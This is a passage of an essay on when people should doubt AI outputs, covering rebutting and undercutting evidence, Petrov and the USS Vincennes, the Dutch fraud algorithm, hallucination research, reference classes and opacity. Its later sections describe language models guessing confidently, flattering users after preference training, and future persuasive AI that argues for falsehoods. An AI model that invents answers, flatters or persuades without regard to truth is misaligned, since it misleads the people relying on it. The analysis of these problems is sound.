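Finally, the system may already have used the evidence. If it had searched the registry before answering, the nurse could not simply multiply the system's odds by the registry's, and would instead need to know how often the system is right about children with no entry.

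### Petrov's missile alarm

Only one of Stanislav Petrov's two main reasons for rejecting the Soviet missile alarm was rebutting evidence. The alarm reported just five missiles, and according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he had repeatedly been told in briefings that an American attack would be massive. The briefings made a five-missile attack improbable before the alarm went off, and less probable afterwards than it would otherwise have been. They would not have been a reason to reject an alarm that reported hundreds of missiles.

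A claim can be so improbable that people should not believe it even when a good system reports it. Suppose the odds of a five-missile attack that night were one to a million, and the system was 1,000 times more likely to report one if it was happening than if it wasn't. After the alarm, the odds of an attack would still have been only one to a thousand.

Petrov also distrusted the Soviet Union's recently installed early-warning system. That was undercutting evidence, because the faults of a new satellite system are no reason to think the United States has not attacked. The sunlight on the clouds was also undercutting evidence, because it would have set off the alarm whether or not there were any missiles.

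The ground radar's failure to detect missiles is harder to classify, because its strength as evidence changed from minute to minute. It was not evidence of anything at first, but it became strong rebutting evidence once any missiles should have risen above the horizon. RFE/RL reports that the radars were still failing to confirm the launches "even minutes later". It is unclear how strong this evidence was when Petrov decided, but waiting would have made it stronger.

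### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the Vincennes believed that the approaching airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an operator had announced an F-14 after seeing a military transponder code on a console. (A transponder answers radar signals with an identifying code.) Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of the report that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and left people to judge the type of aircraft it was tracking.

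The console's range did not follow the plane automatically, and the operator had forgotten to reset it. This was undercutting evidence because it meant the military code may have come from another aircraft, but it did not rule out an approaching fighter.

The flight schedule should have provided rebutting evidence. Cox (2018), a US Navy historian, says in *The Fog of War* that an officer had a sailor check the schedule, and the sailor found no flight. The room was dark, the ship and the airport were in different time zones, and the plane was 27 minutes late. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp quote the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. The sailor was likely to miss the flight even if it was in the schedule, so finding nothing was weak evidence that the plane was not an airliner.

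Other signs pointed to an airliner. The plane was sending a code that civilian aircraft use, but Iranian military planes could send it too. It was inside a commercial air corridor, but Crowe noted that such corridors covered more than half of the Gulf. A fighter on a random course would be in one more than half the time, so an airliner was less than twice as likely as a fighter to be in one.

Crowe was right that neither sign was conclusive, but several weak, independent signs can together be strong evidence. Four such signs, each twice as likely if the plane was an airliner as if it was a fighter, would multiply the odds that it was an airliner by 16. The signs might not have been independent, though, because a fighter pretending to be an airliner would try to produce several of them at once.

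The plane was also climbing, which was stronger evidence against an attack, but the crew thought it was descending. Cox explains that Captain Will Rogers asked about the plane using its old tracking number, 4474. The computer had since reassigned that number to an American jet that was descending far away, over the Gulf of Oman. Three other crew members agreed that the airliner was descending, but Crowe wrote that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had only heard the first report, their agreement added little support to it.

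The best rebutting evidence was on another American ship, the USS Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, saw on his radar that the plane was climbing steadily. He detected none of the signals he would expect from an F-14, and the plane did not react when he pointed a missile radar at it. He correctly judged it to be an airliner but told nobody, because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture. The Vincennes's system did have the data about the climb, but the crew had not taken it in.

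### Hard cases

**Counterexamples.** A single counterexample can refute a general claim, however reliable the claim's source. *Pollockova koncepcia revidovateľného usudzovania a kritika argumentov* (Bielik 2020), a Slovak article on Pollock, gives the example of a non-black raven, which rebuts "all ravens are black" unless it is an albino or someone has painted it. But the counterexample refutes only the general claim. If a system says that a company paid all 400 of its invoices and one is unpaid, the statement is false, but the other 399 may well be paid. If the system had said "nearly all", the unpaid invoice would hardly count against the statement.

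**Refuted arguments.** Finding a mistake in an AI-written proof usually shows that the argument is bad, not that the conclusion is false. Suppose a model says that 97 is prime because it is odd. A user can object that 9 is odd and not prime, but 97 is still prime. If the model says that 91 is prime for the same reason, the user can make the same objection and can also show that the conclusion is false, because 7 × 13 = 91. Repeated failures to prove a statement may be weak evidence that it is false if the system normally proves true statements correctly.

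**An expert's hunch.** Petrov told *The Washington Post* that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", according to the National Security Archive. A hunch is evidence to the extent that the expert's hunches tend to be right. If an expert gets a bad feeling three times as often about false outputs as about true ones, that feeling lowers the odds that an output is true from 19 to 1 (95%) to 19 to 3 (about 86%). That may justify checking the output but not rejecting it. Petrov's success is weak evidence that such hunches are reliable, because people are more likely to retell the story of a hunch that was right than of one that was wrong. His feeling may also have come from the same briefings that made him doubt a five-missile attack, in which case treating the feeling and the doubt as separate evidence would count the briefings twice.

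Some evidence both undercuts the system's report and suggests that the report is false. Suppose a doctor tells the nurse, "I wrote 'vaccinated' in that child's notes by mistake. The parents refused." The system based its report on those notes, so the report no longer counts as evidence, and the odds that the child is vaccinated start from 1 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. If the doctor's statement is also 50 times more likely when a child is unvaccinated, it is much stronger evidence than the missing registry entry, and the odds fall to 1 to 50, or about 2%.

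Evidence of bias in hiring can also be evidence that an output is false. If a system rejects a woman after recommending a man with the same qualifications, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say that the earlier recommendation can rebut the rejection. This works if sex has no bearing on who can do the job, because the system has then given opposite answers to the same question. But the contradiction also undercuts both answers and doesn't show which is correct, since the system may have been wrong to recommend the man.

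### Whether two kinds are enough

Pollock wrote that rebutting and undercutting defeaters are enough to describe every kind of defeat. Bielik objects that they leave out attacks on an argument's premises. Dutant and Littlejohn, who list eight kinds of defeater from the philosophical literature, give an example of such an attack. You think you see beer in the fridge and conclude that your partner has been shopping, then discover that there was no beer. The discovery removes your premise, but it doesn't show that your partner stayed at home or weaken the connection between beer in the fridge and a shopping trip.

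Prakken and Horty explain that Pollock left out such attacks because he was interested in what people can infer from a consistent body of information. Their explanation is a fair defence of his project, but it implies that a full account of how people criticise arguments needs more than his two kinds of attack. The later ASPIC framework includes such attacks as a third kind.

For AI outputs, the two kinds cover more than Bielik's objection suggests. The user usually believes a claim because the system returned it. If the system relied on a false premise, such as a misread date, then its way of reaching the answer was faulty, and discovering this is undercutting evidence. Premise attacks are still needed when the user is wrong about what the system returned. The crew of the Vincennes heard a true report that 4474 was descending, and the computer had tracked the jet correctly. Their mistake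 was the premise that 4474 was still the approaching plane's number.

Bielik also argues that new information can defeat deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Suppose someone reasons that coffee with two sugar cubes tastes sweet and that this cup contains two, so this coffee tastes sweet. Then they learn that somebody has added a spoonful of vinegar. Bielik thinks the premises no longer give them enough reason to accept the conclusion. But as Prakken and Horty point out, nobody can rationally accept the premises of a deductive argument and deny its conclusion. The vinegar is a reason to reject the premise that coffee with two sugar cubes always tastes sweet, so this is another attack on a premise.

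His remaining complaint is that Pollock's scheme provides no way to criticise an irrelevant premise. Suppose someone argues that all ravens are black because every raven so far has been black and Bratislava has a passenger port. The premise about the port is a flaw in the argument, but pointing it out gives nobody a reason to be less confident that all ravens are black, so it does not challenge the conclusion.

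In a harder case from Christopher Peacocke, which Dutant and Littlejohn discuss, someone has a valid proof, but much better mathematicians tell them that it contains a mistake. Because the proof guarantees its conclusion, the report cannot make the conclusion any less probable on a strict probabilistic account. Yet someone who cannot check the proof well seems to have good reason to become less confident. Dutant and Littlejohn propose that defeaters are evidence that a person is not in a position to know the claim. On that view, a user should take an expert's report of an error in an AI-written proof seriously until someone has checked it, even if the proof later turns out to be correct.

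## Evidence that the process was unreliable

Undercutting evidence, which gives reason to doubt that the process behind an output was reliable, is often easier to get than evidence about the claim itself. For example, a receptionist who cannot read a scan can still notice that it belongs to another patient.

### A definition

*Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath, 2021) sets out John Pollock and Joseph Cruz's 1999 definition of an undercutting defeater. If someone believes Q because they believe P, an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were true. In McGrath's example, a reader believes that an official got a witness to lie because Buzzfeed reported it. The reader then learns that the reporters relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter. The official may still be guilty, but Buzzfeed might have published the same story even if the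 official were innocent.

Matthew Kotzen's version, which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp quote, measures how much support the output gives. Call the claim H, the output E and the background information K. The degree of support is

dc(E, H, K) = log [ p(E | H & K) / p(E | not-H & K) ]

The fraction compares how probable this output would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The logarithm is positive when the output supports the claim, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it counts against the claim. New information D is undercutting evidence if adding it to the background lowers the support:

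dc(E, H, K & D) < dc(E, H, K)

The system that reads children's medical notes reports "vaccinated" for 95% of vaccinated children and 5% of unvaccinated ones, a ratio of 19, whose base-10 logarithm is 1.28. The nurse then learns that this child's notes are handwritten, and that for such notes the figures are 60% and 40%. The ratio falls to 1.5 and its logarithm to 0.18. If half of the children with handwritten notes are vaccinated, the probability that this child is vaccinated falls from 95% to 60%.

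If the system had received a blank page and picked an answer at random, its report would be no evidence of whether the child was vaccinated. If a software fault had swapped the two labels, a report of "vaccinated" would be good evidence that the child was not.

The definition is about how much the output supports the claim, and a claim can lose that support and still become more probable. Suppose the doctor says, "I wrote 'vaccinated' in those notes by mistake, but I gave the vaccine the next day." The system's report no longer gives any evidence that the child is vaccinated, but the nurse should be more confident of it than before.

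### Suspending judgement

When undercutting evidence removes all of an output's support, the user goes back to the odds they would have given without the output. People often ask AI systems questions they cannot answer themselves, so those odds may be close to even, in which case they should suspend judgement. But if 90% of local children are vaccinated, a nurse who discards the system's report on one child should still think that child is probably vaccinated.

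An official who suspends judgement after learning that a fraud label is unreliable must still pay the benefit, withhold it or investigate further. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that a user with only undercutting evidence may have no clearly right decision. The choice then depends on how bad each mistake would be and on what the official would have done without the system. Warnings also take time to read, so designers must decide how strong a warning must be before users see it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think this threshold should depend on the stakes, since people want more certainty before ordering a missile strike than before rejecting a job applicant.

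### When the user is wrong about the source

Undercutting evidence is about a particular source, and people can be mistaken about which source they are using. McGrath discusses an example adapted from Scott Sturgeon, in which a milk taster thinks she judges milk by taste but really judges it by smell. Someone tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating smells. She still believes the milk is fresh because she thinks she didn't rely on smell. Sturgeon thinks her belief is still justified, and concludes that undercutting evidence works only through people's beliefs about their sources.

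McGrath replies that Sturgeon has found a third kind of defeat, "higher-order" defeat, which is a reason to think that one's belief has an unreliable basis, whatever its actual basis is. McGrath thinks Pollock's simpler account is roughly right when people infer one claim from another. Most reliance on AI involves this kind of inference, since the user reasons from "the system returned this" to "this is true".

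Chatbot users can easily make the taster's mistake. A chatbot may answer from a web search or from what it learned in training, and users may not know which. Suppose a user believes an answer came from a search, then hears that the search tool was returning outdated pages that day. If the model never searched, the fault didn't affect the answer, but the user still has a good reason to be less confident until they find out whether it searched.

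### Five sources of error

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest listing the ways an AI system can produce wrong outputs, much as engineers list the ways a machine can fail before they build it. They distinguish five sources of error, each with its own warning signs.

A system can be inaccurate even on cases much like those in its tests. Users can't tell from the overall error rate which outputs are wrong, so they need evidence about each one. The system might report its uncertainty about each label, or show which inputs had the most weight. Designers can also keep a log of the inputs behind past mistakes and warn users when the same combination recurs.

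An algorithm can become unreliable when the data changes. The Dutch tax agency's fraud algorithm was meant to catch schemes like one in which criminals had Bulgarians register at fake Dutch addresses and claim benefits. After that fraud became public, the criminals moved to other regions and methods. Many people who worked with the system knew this, but nobody updated the model. A program that flags cases unlike the training data can warn users about such changes. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite one experiment in which these flags helped people make better decisions, and another in which people without instructions seemed to rely on an algorithm more when the data had changed.

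A relevant fact missing from a system's inputs is a warning sign, as when an employability estimate ignores skills that a claimant learned outside school. Anyone with a list of the inputs can look for such gaps without understanding the model. But the Dutch agency did not publish all of its indicators, and applicants could not add information during the first stage of review.

An evaluator can test for bias by changing only an applicant's nationality or sex and running the system again. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would show the official any resulting change in the output as rebutting evidence, but it seems better described as undercutting evidence. If a fraud label disappears when the evaluator deletes the applicant's second nationality, the official learns that the label depended on nationality, but not whether the applicant is honest. The Dutch algorithm mislabelled many people with dual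 nationality, and this test would probably have exposed the problem before the agency decided to stop using that information in June 2019.

Spurious correlations are the hardest to detect. A model may rely on a pattern that exists in its training data but reflects no real connection in the world. Systems that infer emotions from facial expressions have this problem. If the test cases come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same pattern, so the model will do well on them. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp know of no readily available tool that flags spurious correlations, and they advise designers to check the scientific literature before building anything.

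The Dutch officials saw none of these warning signs. Managers had deliberately given them as little information as possible, and at the first stage the officials could see only whether the system had flagged an application as suspicious.

### The same errors in language models

All five sources of error affect language models too. General inaccuracy sometimes comes from the way a model represents text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1. Counting letters is hard for models because they process tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in a chain of thought before answering and counted correctly. A question about spelling was therefore a reason to doubt DeepSeek-V3's answer but not DeepSeek-R1's.

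A model's answer is less reliable when the fact in question, such as a tax rate, may have changed since training ended, unless the model looks it up. Unusual wording can also take a question outside the range of the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may lead some models to a wrong answer.

Users can often supply the information a model is missing. For example, a model asked about redundancy pay may not know which country the user works in. If a human adviser would have asked a question before answering and the model did not, that is a warning sign. Users can test for bias by changing a name and asking again, much as Wilson and Caliskan did with résumés. If a model gives the standard answer to a famous riddle after someone has changed a detail that matters, it may be relying on a spurious correlation.

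Kalai and colleagues also point to false training data, which is not on Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's list. A popular misconception may occur in thousands of documents, and a model can learn it as easily as a fact. A second model may well have learned the same misconception.

### Why models guess

Language models often give a precise answer when they have no basis for one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month format, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. The correct date is in autumn.

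Their explanation begins with pre-training. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if an evaluator counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

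error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, and pre-training tends to make it small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is small too. If the training data contain no information about someone's birthday, the model's error rate when judging whether a date is correct will be near one half. Its error rate when stating the birthday must then be close to 1. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly, and δ would be large.

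The same approach gives an estimate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. When a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next items will probably be ones the sample missed. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

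Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while a guess might earn some. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can also earn more reward for a plausible invention than for admitting that it is unsure.

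In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer every question twice, and withheld the answer if the model judged the two versions inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to about 9%. It also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a ranking by accuracy alone would favour the version without this check, which gave about three times as many wrong answers.

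The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. When the researchers announced penalties equivalent to losing three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

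A precise birth date for an obscure person therefore deserves little trust unless the model looked it up. But the same account also explains why models get country capitals right, so "models are trained to guess" is a poor challenge to the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination, meaning a confident and plausible falsehood, on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, using a database, a calculator and an instruction to say "I don't know" to everything else. Even if Xu and colleagues are right about every useful model, their proof does not show how often a model will be wrong or on which questions, so it gives a user no more reason to doubt a particular answer than "it could be wrong" does.

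### The reference class problem

Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 98% of familiar cases, which resemble its training data, and in 68% of unfamiliar ones. If 90% of its cases are familiar, it is right 95% of the time overall (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%). A doctor who knows only the overall figure can be 95% confident in a diagnosis. If the doctor then learns that the case is unfamiliar, that confidence should fall to 68%, even though nothing about the patient counts against the diagnosis. If the case is familiar, it should rise to 98%.

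All three percentages are correct, but they describe different reference classes. Every case belongs to many classes, and the reference class problem is deciding which class's figure to use for a given case. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) traces the problem to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach and cites Alan Hájek's argument that it affects every theory of probability that tells people what to believe.

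Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works for the unfamiliar diagnosis, because the unfamiliar cases are a subset of all cases. It gives no answer when a case belongs to two overlapping classes with different rates and neither contains the other, which is the situation *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) describes.

Suppose a system was correct for 970 of 1,000 patients over 80, and for 400 of 500 patients whose X-rays came from a portable machine. A new patient is 85 and had a portable X-ray. Should the doctor be 97% or 80% confident? If only 20 of the tested patients were in both groups, the totals don't help, because the system could have been right about all 20 or wrong about all 20. The doctor needs the results for those 20 patients, and even those would be a small sample.

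A narrower reference class helps only if it is relevant. If a system did badly on patients born on a Tuesday, that is no reason to trust its diagnosis of another such patient less, unless there is some reason to expect the pattern to continue. Using the wrong class can be unjust as well as mistaken. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* describes a woman at a club who took one of its members, the historian John Hope Franklin, for an attendant because of his race. She would have done better to consider whether he was wearing a uniform or dinner clothes.

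Hu shows that a system which makes any mistakes must be miscalibrated for some group, because one can always define a group consisting of exactly the people it gets wrong. She uses this to argue against a common view of fairness, that a given risk score "means the same thing" for Black and white defendants if the scores are equally well calibrated for both. Each defendant also belongs to an age group, a neighbourhood and many other groups, and the score may be badly calibrated for some of them, so a judge can't tell from calibration by race what the score means for a particular defendant.

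Her argument also creates a difficulty for challengers, because if every imperfect system fails on some class of cases, finding such a class does little to support a challenge. A challenger should be able to tell that the case belongs to the class before knowing whether the output is right, so "the cases it gets wrong" does not qualify. There should also be some reason to expect the poor record to continue. If someone searched through hundreds of groups and reported the one with the worst results, those results may be due to chance, and the challenger should check whether they hold on new cases.

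Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that any group of similar cases gives the one true probability for a particular case. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably by treating her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looking up how often such women develop the disease. Doctors who used other facts about her could have reached a different number. Höltgen thinks every probability depends on such a choice, including the one-in-six chance of rolling a given number on a die.

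Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if their sum equals the number of predicted events that happen. Höltgen proves that people can correctly forecast their total gains and losses if their predictions are calibrated on each set of outcomes that matter equally to them. Suppose a clinic uses a system that is right in 95% of 1,000 cases. In 900 of them a mistake means a second appointment, and in 100 it means a missed cancer. If the clinic applies the 95% figure to those 100 cases, it will expect five missed cancers. But all 50 of the system's mistakes could be missed cancers without changing the overall figure. The clinic should therefore measure reliability separately for the cases where mistakes are more serious.

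This is good advice for a clinic that makes thousands of decisions, but it helps a single patient less. A patient with one scan can reasonably ask about any feature of it that might make the system less reliable.

### How many trials are enough

Narrow reference classes contain few cases, and a short test can't establish high reliability. Suppose a system makes no mistakes in 30 trials. If its true error rate were 10%, it would have a 4% chance of doing so well (0.9 to the 30th power). If the rate were 5%, the chance would be 21%. The upper 95% limit is the error rate at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance. For 30 trials, that limit is 9.5%.

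When a system makes no errors in a set of trials, the upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of trials. No errors in 300 trials gives a limit of about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error in 30 trials raises the limit from about 10% to about 15%.

The limit is not the most likely error rate. Someone who initially considered every error rate equally likely would expect about one error in 32 cases after seeing 30 perfect trials. "You only tested it 30 times" is therefore a good challenge to a claim that the system is 99% reliable, but it does not show that the system is bad.

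These calculations assume that the trials are independent and come from the class of cases in question. Asking a chatbot the same 30 questions ten times each does not produce 300 independent trials. A random sample may also contain very few of the cases that matter. In the diagnostic example, 300 random trials would include only about 30 unfamiliar cases. If the system got 20 of those right, its true reliability on unfamiliar cases could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

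### The argument from training aims

Some critics reject all language model output because of how the models are trained. Developers train models to produce likely text, and then text that people like. The critics argue that neither aim is truth, so a model's output is no reason to believe a claim. In Kotzen's formula, the output would be equally probable whether the claim was true or false, so its support for the claim would always be zero.

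Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc make the best case for this view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words in which learned probabilities determine each step. Nothing in the walk compares a sentence with the world, so the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. A sentence is true only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or something outside the model constrains them. They argue that making models larger "sharpens likelihood, not validity", and that adding search tools makes a system more convincing without adding to its knowledge. Training on human preferences strengthens their case, since raters may reward confidence whether or not the answer is right.

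Relying on a model may be like relying on Ernie, a character in *Problems for Credulism*. Ernie says that a pet called Precious is a bird, which is a reason to think that Precious can fly. Then Ursula reveals that Ernie was guessing. Precious may still be a bird, but Ernie's statement is no longer evidence of it.

The weakness of the argument is that a process can track the truth without aiming at it. In dry places trees grow more in wet years, so their rings are good evidence of past rainfall even though recording it is not their purpose. Likely text can be good evidence for a similar reason. "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" because the people who wrote those sentences knew the capital. If the capital had been Lyon, they would have written "Lyon", and the model would have learned that instead.

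Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models have no reasons of their own for what they output, but says that they reliably pass on information that people have already justified. Hila worries that people who depend on such answers will stop learning how to evaluate them. That may be a serious problem, but it doesn't make the answers less likely to be true.

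Research also contradicts the claim that nothing inside a model separates true statements from false ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. The claim's premise also no longer describes all of training, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does reward correct answers.

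People can measure whether an output supports a claim. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones in some field, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a similar statement is true by nine, whatever the developers trained the model to do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the model still doesn't understand the statement. They may be right, but a model's answer can be evidence without understanding, just as a thermometer's reading is.

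A model that scores well on a test may still do badly on questions unlike those in the test. How the model was trained suggests where its errors are likely. Training to produce likely text may lead it to repeat popular misconceptions and get obscure facts wrong. Training to produce pleasing text may lead it to flatter, so a user who asks a chatbot whether their first novel is brilliant has a specific reason to distrust a "yes".

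### Highly persuasive AI

When a system gives an argument instead of a bare answer, people may judge the argument on its merits and pay little attention to the system's record. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that judging arguments this way could stop working. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that training problems may prevent such systems from being reliably truthful. If both predictions come true and persuasive AI-written arguments are widespread, the paper concludes, people will have less warrant for any belief they form through argument.

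Kotzen's measure shows why. Suppose a reader finds 80% of arguments for true conclusions convincing, and 20% of arguments for false ones. Being convinced then makes the odds that the conclusion is true four times as high. But suppose a system can convince the same reader 98% of the time when its conclusion is true and 95% of the time when it is false. Being convinced then multiplies the odds by only 1.03, so it is almost worthless as evidence. Being convinced by a person's argument would also become weaker evidence if readers could not tell who had written it.

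The conclusion depends as much on the prediction that these systems will not be reliably truthful as on their persuasiveness. If a system argued only for true conclusions, readers could safely believe it however persuasive it was, because its arguing for a conclusion would be good evidence that the conclusion was true. The conclusion also applies less to arguments that readers can check in some other way. A reader can run code or put a formal proof through a checking program, but there is no such check for an argument about whether the state should raise the pension age.

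McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, is less alarmed about persuasive power, since recent research suggests that AI is roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts. McKenna mainly worries that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. This could undercut beliefs even if AI never became more persuasive than people. Someone who has never seen a good objection to a policy usually has some reason to think there isn't one. They would have much less reason if a few companies' systems had chosen most of the arguments they read.

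## Whether opacity is a ground for doubt

Undercutting evidence usually comes from knowing something about a process, such as which inputs it used or where it has failed before. People who use a learned model often know little about either, and some critics treat that ignorance as a reason to distrust everything the model returns. If they are right, a challenger only has to point out that nobody can explain how the model reached its answer, and doesn't need to find a missing input or a bad test result.

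### What opacity is

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the ones that bear on whether its result should be believed. A payroll program can therefore be opaque to an employee who can't read code but transparent to the programmer who wrote it. Humphreys calls a process "essentially" opaque to people if human limits prevent them from knowing all of those elements.

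Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that people can fail to know the steps of a computation in two ways. They may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them as it goes, or they may have access to every step but be unable to check them all. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can justify each step of a program that prints "hello world", but a large simulation has far too many steps for anyone to do this.

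Opacity also has several causes, which Jenna Burrell separated in a 2016 article on machine learning. One is secrecy, which disclosure removes. Officials at the Dutch tax agency could not see why the system had flagged an application because their managers kept the reasons from them. Another is a lack of technical knowledge. An applicant who knows no statistics may not understand a published formula, but can ask someone who does. A third is the scale of a learned model, which neither disclosure nor expert help overcomes. Anyone can download the weights of some language models, and an engineer can follow any single multiplication, but no team could follow the billions of multiplications that produce each word.

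Humphreys traced this last kind of opacity to speed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes a passage in which Humphreys imagines slowing a computation down until a person could examine every step, and says that it would then be transparent. This is convincing for an accounting program, where each step adds or subtracts a sum of money, but less so for a learned model. Someone who examined every multiplication would still not know which ones led to the answer "tumour".

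Julian Newman blames opacity on poor software engineering, because programmers can more easily find and correct errors in a program with well-designed modules. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also hides details, so that people working on one part don't have to think about the others. In any case, Newman's remedy is for programs that people write, and training does not divide a model's weights into modules that anyone chose.

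### The argument from opacity

The argument against relying on opaque models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person may rely on an output only if they can see how the process reached it.
2. With a learned model, nobody can see this.
3. So nobody may rely on a learned model's output, and every such output is open to challenge.

The second premise is roughly true, because researchers can explain parts of some models but can't trace everything that leads to an ordinary answer. The dispute is about the first premise.

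The coin-flipping algorithm is completely transparent, but its output is worthless as evidence. This is consistent with the premise that seeing the process is necessary for reliance, since the premise doesn't claim that it is sufficient. But the example suggests that seeing the process is useful because it shows how reliable the output is. Someone who understands the coin knows it is right half the time, and they could have learned the same thing by counting its correct answers over 1,000 flips.

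*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) offers a counterexample to the premise. It borrows a story from the philosopher Richard Feldman in which a novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert is justified but can't say exactly how they recognised the bird. Smart and colleagues compare the expert to a classifier that has learned from millions of bird pictures. They argue that if the classifier names the right bird a very high percentage of the time, people may believe it without knowing which features it used.

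Human vision would fail the first premise too. People could tell whether a door was closed thousands of years before anyone knew what a retina was. Vision does have limits, in people and in other animals. Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. Crude oil polarises light more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. Their eyes are a good guide to water only where the shiny surfaces are ponds. People have had a lifetime of feedback on their own eyesight, which a defender of the premise might cite as a difference, but that feedback is a track record, and an opaque machine can have one too.

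Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp seems to support the premise. In the version that *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes, a surgeon implants a tiny and very accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head, and the device makes him think of the current temperature. He doesn't know that the device is there and has never checked his thoughts against a thermometer. Many philosophers say that his beliefs about the temperature aren't justified, even though they are nearly always right. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* replies that Lehrer leaves out so much that readers make mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation.

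Suppose Truetemp starts checking his thoughts about the temperature against a thermometer, and they match it 200 days in a row. He still has no idea where the thoughts come from, but he now has good reason to rely on them. So his problem in the original story was a lack of evidence that the thoughts were accurate. An explanation of the device would have helped only if it gave him such evidence.

These cases support a weaker premise, that people may rely on an output only if they have good enough reason to think the process is reliable in similar cases. The sceptical conclusion doesn't follow from this premise, because tests can give them that reason. Whether tests do so depends on the system and the kind of case.

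### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek developed a theory of this kind for computer simulations, starting from the process reliabilism that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that, on Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable, so the theory seems to count Truetemp as justified. Under Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, researchers must also give reasons for thinking that a computation is reliable, and Truetemp could give no such reasons.

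Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the world. The second is robustness, which researchers can test by seeing whether differently built models agree. Their example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that tracked whole populations. Both used the same starting conditions, so they could agree even if those conditions were wrong. The third source is a history of successes and failures with similar methods, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

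Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the reasons, now called reliability indicators, into three types:

- *Technical performance*: how people collected the data, built and tested the system, and how often it makes mistakes.
- *Scientific practice*: how well the system incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
- *Social construction of reliability*: whether the system and its outputs survive debate, replication and further experiments by other people.

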